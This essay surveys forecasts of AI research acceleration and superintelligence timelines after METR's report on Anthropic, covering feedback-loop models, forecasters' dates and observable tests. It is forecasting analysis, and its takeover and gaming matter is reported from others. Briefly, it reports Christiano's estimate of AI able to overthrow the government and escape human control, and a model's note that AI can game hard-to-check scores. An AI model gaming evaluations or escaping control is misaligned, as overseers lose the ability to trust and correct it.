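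The series reaches infinite progress after twelve months. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and expects software to reach a ceiling first, though very far above today's AI. The table adds the labour uplift each step would need on the most favourable assumption about compute, p = 0. These uplift figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find, which would raise the later ones.

| Pace multiplier | Date on Cotra's schedule | Time since previous doubling | Labour uplift required |
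|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | November 2026 | About a year | 6–9 |
| 4 | May 2027 | 6 months | 30–49 |
| 8 | August 2027 | 3 months | 130–225 |
| 16 | Late September 2027 | 6 weeks | 550–960 |

On this schedule, Anthropic would pass a tenfold pace around the end of August 2027. That would require labour uplift to rise about fivefold by May and more than fourfold again by August.

Forethought's equation can be used to check how demanding the schedule is. It counts a year of overall progress as eight doublings of software. If m is 0.3, r must be about 1.7 for the pace to double after those eight doublings. This matches Davidson and Houlden's estimate before they subtract for the ideas that researchers will use up before full automation, so the first step doesn't need an extreme assumption about r.

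The later steps require r to stay at 1.7, but Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress. If AI already did all the research at Anthropic and r started at 1.7 today, the pace of progress would peak at about ten times its old level within roughly a year and then slow. The peak would be only about four times the old level if r started at 1.4, and above 70 times if it started at 2.4. Nobody can measure r precisely enough to choose between these outcomes.

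AI doesn't yet do all the research. Some of the recent acceleration probably came from AI taking over tasks that people used to do, which can happen only once per task. Progress could be faster than in the illustration for a while as AI takes over the remaining tasks, or slower if people keep doing the most important ones.

Cotra's starting point is also uncertain. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI after counting research compute separately. If AI alone had raised the pace only 1.5-fold over the same year of progress, each doubling of the pace would take 1.7 years' worth of progress. The next doubling would take about ten months at today's pace instead of six.

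The time it takes to develop each model generation limits the schedule further. Anthropic could plausibly train and start using an improved model within six months, and perhaps another within the following three. The next doubling would require a new generation in six weeks, and the one after that in three weeks, including experiments and testing as well as training. If developing a generation can't take less than about three months, the pace could still rise, but only if each new model brought a larger improvement than the last.

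A tenfold speed-up on well-specified tasks might not produce superintelligence. Ord warns that a measure such as effective compute could grow enormously while AI stayed weak at work that is hard to score automatically. The pace could plausibly double again in 2027, particularly since Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Superintelligence within that year would require the feedback loop to stay as strong through several more doublings, and there is much less evidence for that.

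## What forecasters expect before 2030

Forecasters looking at the same evidence give very different dates for highly capable AI, partly because they are forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses three milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

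None of these milestones is the same as AI progress becoming ten times as fast as in the past. Forethought's median estimate is that fully automating software research would initially make overall AI progress about five times as fast, so an SAR could arrive some time before the tenfold speedup.

In 2025, most forecasters thought even a threefold acceleration unlikely. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked both groups to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' median barely changed.

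### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had thought. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029 at 50%.

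In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an SAR would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The biggest reason they changed their forecasts was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of this speedup by November. The AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach that speedup until about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update.

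METR's main numbers give roughly the same figure of 1.7. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, to the original speed of 1. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of the range that METR would find unsurprising, the same calculation gives 1.24, and there would be much less for the new forecast to explain.

The AI Futures Model treats research as the product of judgement and experiments. In simplified form:

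growth rate of software ∝ (research taste × experiments run) ÷ (software efficiency)^β

In this model, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. A company replaces researchers once AI's taste surpasses theirs, so its average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly. Compute follows a fixed path, growing about 2.8-fold a year.

To use METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. They also tried several simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend until it reaches an SAR.

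| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures that match 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
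| Speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of the trend-based methods ignore any further acceleration from automation, so they should predict dates that are too late. On the other hand, staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The agreement between the dates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on data about Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR's estimate is too high, those methods will all be wrong in the same direction.

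The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from a small and unusual group of simulations, in which AI typically already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies a less steep rise to November, the forecast moved later. Selecting simulations this way can correct for slightly wrong inputs, but not for something important missing from the model.

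Lifland and colleagues examined both the model's inputs and its structure but reached no strong conclusion about why it had failed, and they called the analysis highly preliminary. One of their calculations suggests that each additional point on the capability index has recently increased AI's help by more than the point before. A forecast that assumed a steady relationship would have missed this. The August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), favoured a method for coding that makes this kind of assumption. It started with how much AI sped engineers up beyond their normal pace, estimated how long that gain took to double, and extended the trend until AI could replace the engineers.

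Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also asks why the report changed people's views so much, given that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a similar acceleration.

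### Patel's and Christiano's forecasts

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

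Part of Patel's evidence is the measured speed-up, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. The rest is AI's progress in mathematics. Language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

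Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI lab mostly wants a method that works. Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers had identified its central mechanism, attention, before 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

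Since the transformer already helped in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, a patient AI that tried many combinations of known ideas might have noticed it with little compute. But the comparison with mathematics is incomplete in an important way, because a computer can check a proof with little hardware, while checking a new training method requires training models, sometimes large ones.

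Patel doesn't think today's models could do most office jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that they lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. His forecast therefore relies on automated AI research to supply those abilities.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a shorter deadline but a lower probability. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, unless developers slow down. An AI might reach that point while still being worse than the best experts at many jobs, so his forecast isn't directly comparable with one for TED-AI.

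Christiano wants labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He sees a 50% chance of disaster if they press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

In September 2026, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam argued against runaway self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). AI already helps to improve itself, Naam writes, but the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The main reason is diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and labs may need better AI merely to stop progress from slowing. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly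 any other technology.

A simple illustration shows what a loop can do without running away. Suppose that each unit of progress leads, through AI's help with research, to g further units. Then:

speed-up from AI = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

The loop sustains itself when g reaches 1. If Naam's estimate corresponds to a g of 0.1 to 0.2, AI would be making progress only 11% to 25% faster, and the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated implies a g of about 0.4, in which case the loop would have to become about two and a half times stronger.

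METR's estimate, published less than six weeks after Naam's essay, is therefore the best available reply to it, particularly to the claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. The estimate doesn't refute the essay's conclusion, because 0.4 is well short of 1. But g should rise as AI takes over more of the research, and nobody knows whether it will rise faster than ideas get harder to find.

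Earlier evidence of acceleration is also mixed. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers' recent training hasn't focused on. Progress may have accelerated mostly on the kinds of tasks that developers train for.

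### How well AI does real research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, written after METR's report came out, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on real work. The benchmark trends implied that on 1 September the best AI would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length of the tasks on which AI reached 80% inside OpenAI, and 177 times the length at Google. Those ratios imply tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted.

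Naam discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no AI can reach 80%. Another objection is that Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam replies to Anthropic's side of the argument partly by criticising its secrecy, and calls it irresponsible to have withheld METR's most compelling evidence.

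AI can also speed up research even when it often fails. One Anthropic researcher gives agents ten ideas at once to build and test, according to 凤凰网's report on METR's interviews. If only six of the ten work, the researcher may still have saved several days. Naam's data are therefore weak evidence against the present speed-up, but better evidence against an SAR in 2027, since an AI that replaces every researcher has to notice and repair its own failures.

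Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in 2025 that research is much messier than benchmarks. He wrote in *State of play of AI progress* that labs treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for data that looks practically identical to the test questions, so a sharp rise in a score may reflect where a lab directed its effort. Research depends on looking through data, building intuitions and gambling on large runs. For instance, while training the model Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of synthetic instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score.

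Patel's argument suggests the reply that an AI able to test thousands of small datasets would have many more chances of a lucky find. Some of Lambert's case is also out of date. Lambert asked why models that had read so much had made no discoveries, but they have since made important ones in mathematics. Lambert also expected AI to make a lot of progress without an obvious acceleration, but METR's estimate contradicts this, at least for Anthropic.

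The argument about judgement fits later evidence better. AI used compute more efficiently than human experts in TasteVal, which gave it a clear score to improve, but was much worse than people at judging research proposals in TASTE.

### Whether compute explains the speed-up

Lambert also thought compute would limit any feedback loop. He argued that labs were so short of chips that they were unlikely to let AI systems doing research freely use billions of dollars' worth, and that progress depended too heavily on added compute to sustain itself. In 2026 OpenAI gave coding agents a much larger share of its research compute, which counts somewhat against his first reason, though people still decided what the agents worked on.

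In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) has since estimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration could be due to extra experiment compute. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the same formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress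 only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

That uplift measures the gain over GPT-5.2, so AI's total help must be greater. GPT-5.2 is still a reasonable baseline for explaining an acceleration that began in late 2025. Putting both of Tadepalli's effects into the formula gives a pace multiplier of about 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure that low, but it is below the 95% interval for METR's main estimate, which starts at 1.5. Compute and a modest uplift could therefore account for much of the acceleration, but probably not all of it unless METR overestimated the pace or Anthropic's researchers gain considerably more from AI than OpenAI's do.

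Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. In Tadepalli's account, many observers had stopped counting it as a frontier lab, yet its newest Gemini models compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal AI were now the main source of progress, the labs that had it should have pulled further ahead. Google's large supply of chips could explain part of the recovery, which would support Tadepalli's point that compute is important.

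### From AI research to other work

Even an SAR in 2027 might not lead quickly to AI that beats experts at everything. Tadepalli notes that many people with later forecasts accept that AI will automate AI research but expect a shortage of data from other kinds of work to slow progress afterwards. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds.

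ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post, adapted the AI Futures Model to see how much this matters. The adapted model divides research taste in two. One part is the ability to tell whether a gain in a small experiment will hold up in a large run, which researchers can check by doing the run. The other is the ability to tell whether a higher score means that a model is really more useful, which is harder to check and easier for an AI to game.

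In the AI Futures Model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace, enough to take a median researcher to roughly the top 0.1%. When ronbodkin applied that rate both to taste that is easy to check and to taste that is hard to check, the forecast date for TED-AI was June 2027. Lowering the rate for the hard-to-check kind to half a standard deviation a year moved the date to February 2029, still before 2030. The lower rate is a guess, so the post is better evidence of how sensitive the forecast is to that rate than of any particular date.

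Christiano answers the shortage of data differently, arguing in the interview that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. On that view, whether AI first learns to do every office job matters less than whether it becomes very good at a few dangerous things.

### How past forecasts erred

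Most past forecasts underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he predicted that models would reach 32% on the difficult FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

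A small error in the assumed rate of software progress can cause a large error in a forecast. In 2020, Cotra modeled when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the model was impressively close on spending and the price of computation, but that it assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. Over six years, the first rate gives a fivefold gain and the second more than 700-fold.

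The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By the group's own estimate, cited in a discussion on Second Thoughts, AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied there that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

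By November, the same group judged that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing within a year could mean that AI's help rose very quickly, or that the two estimates measured different things, since the later one depended on METR's access to Anthropic.

The general record of underestimates is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will stall, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an SAR will arrive in 2027. Most of the scored forecasts concerned benchmarks, revenue and other easily counted things, and someone can underestimate AI's test scores while overestimating what those scores lead to. Forecasters have also revised their views sharply since making the predictions that Todd scored, so someone who expected too little in 2025 may expect too much after reading METR's report.

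### What to look for from 2027 to 2029

Several forecasts are specific enough for events to prove them wrong. The table includes one from Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR likely | End of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI, 35–65% chance | End of 2027 |
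| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, one in three chance | November 2027 |
| Erdil | AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and fold laundry at about human speed | End of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, over 50% chance | End of 2028 |
| Erdil | The same, about 20% chance | End of 2028 |
| ronbodkin | TED-AI, if taste that is hard to check improves slowly | February 2029 |
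| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different. If no such AI exists by the end of 2028, that will count against Kokotajlo's view, but someone who thought there was slightly more than a 50% chance of one by then won't have made an absurd mistake.

Measurements inside the labs should distinguish between the views sooner. Another year of scores should show whether progress at Anthropic is still accelerating, as expected if a feedback loop is strengthening, or has settled at a new, faster rate. The length of real work tasks that AI can complete would be especially informative. Naam's case would look weak if, by the end of 2027, AI inside OpenAI and Google had gone from completing tasks of minutes to tasks of several days at 80% success. If AI there still often failed at tasks of an hour or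 two by then, the forecast of an SAR would look weak.

Labs' spending is harder to misreport. A company with an SAR would have little reason to keep paying human researchers enormous salaries instead of giving its AI more chips. Lambert proposed a similar test in 2025. If extra research compute brought extremely rapid progress, labs would give serving customers much lower priority, so a fall in the share of compute used for research would suggest that the loop is weak. That share could also fall for other reasons, such as a lab needing revenue to pay for its next data centre.

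Lifland and colleagues, Christiano and Mowshowitz all assume in their forecasts that developers press ahead, so a deliberate slowdown would make their dates a poor test of who was right. If the labs paused in the middle of 2027 and there was no SAR that December, the best evidence would be how fast the models had been improving in the months before the pause.
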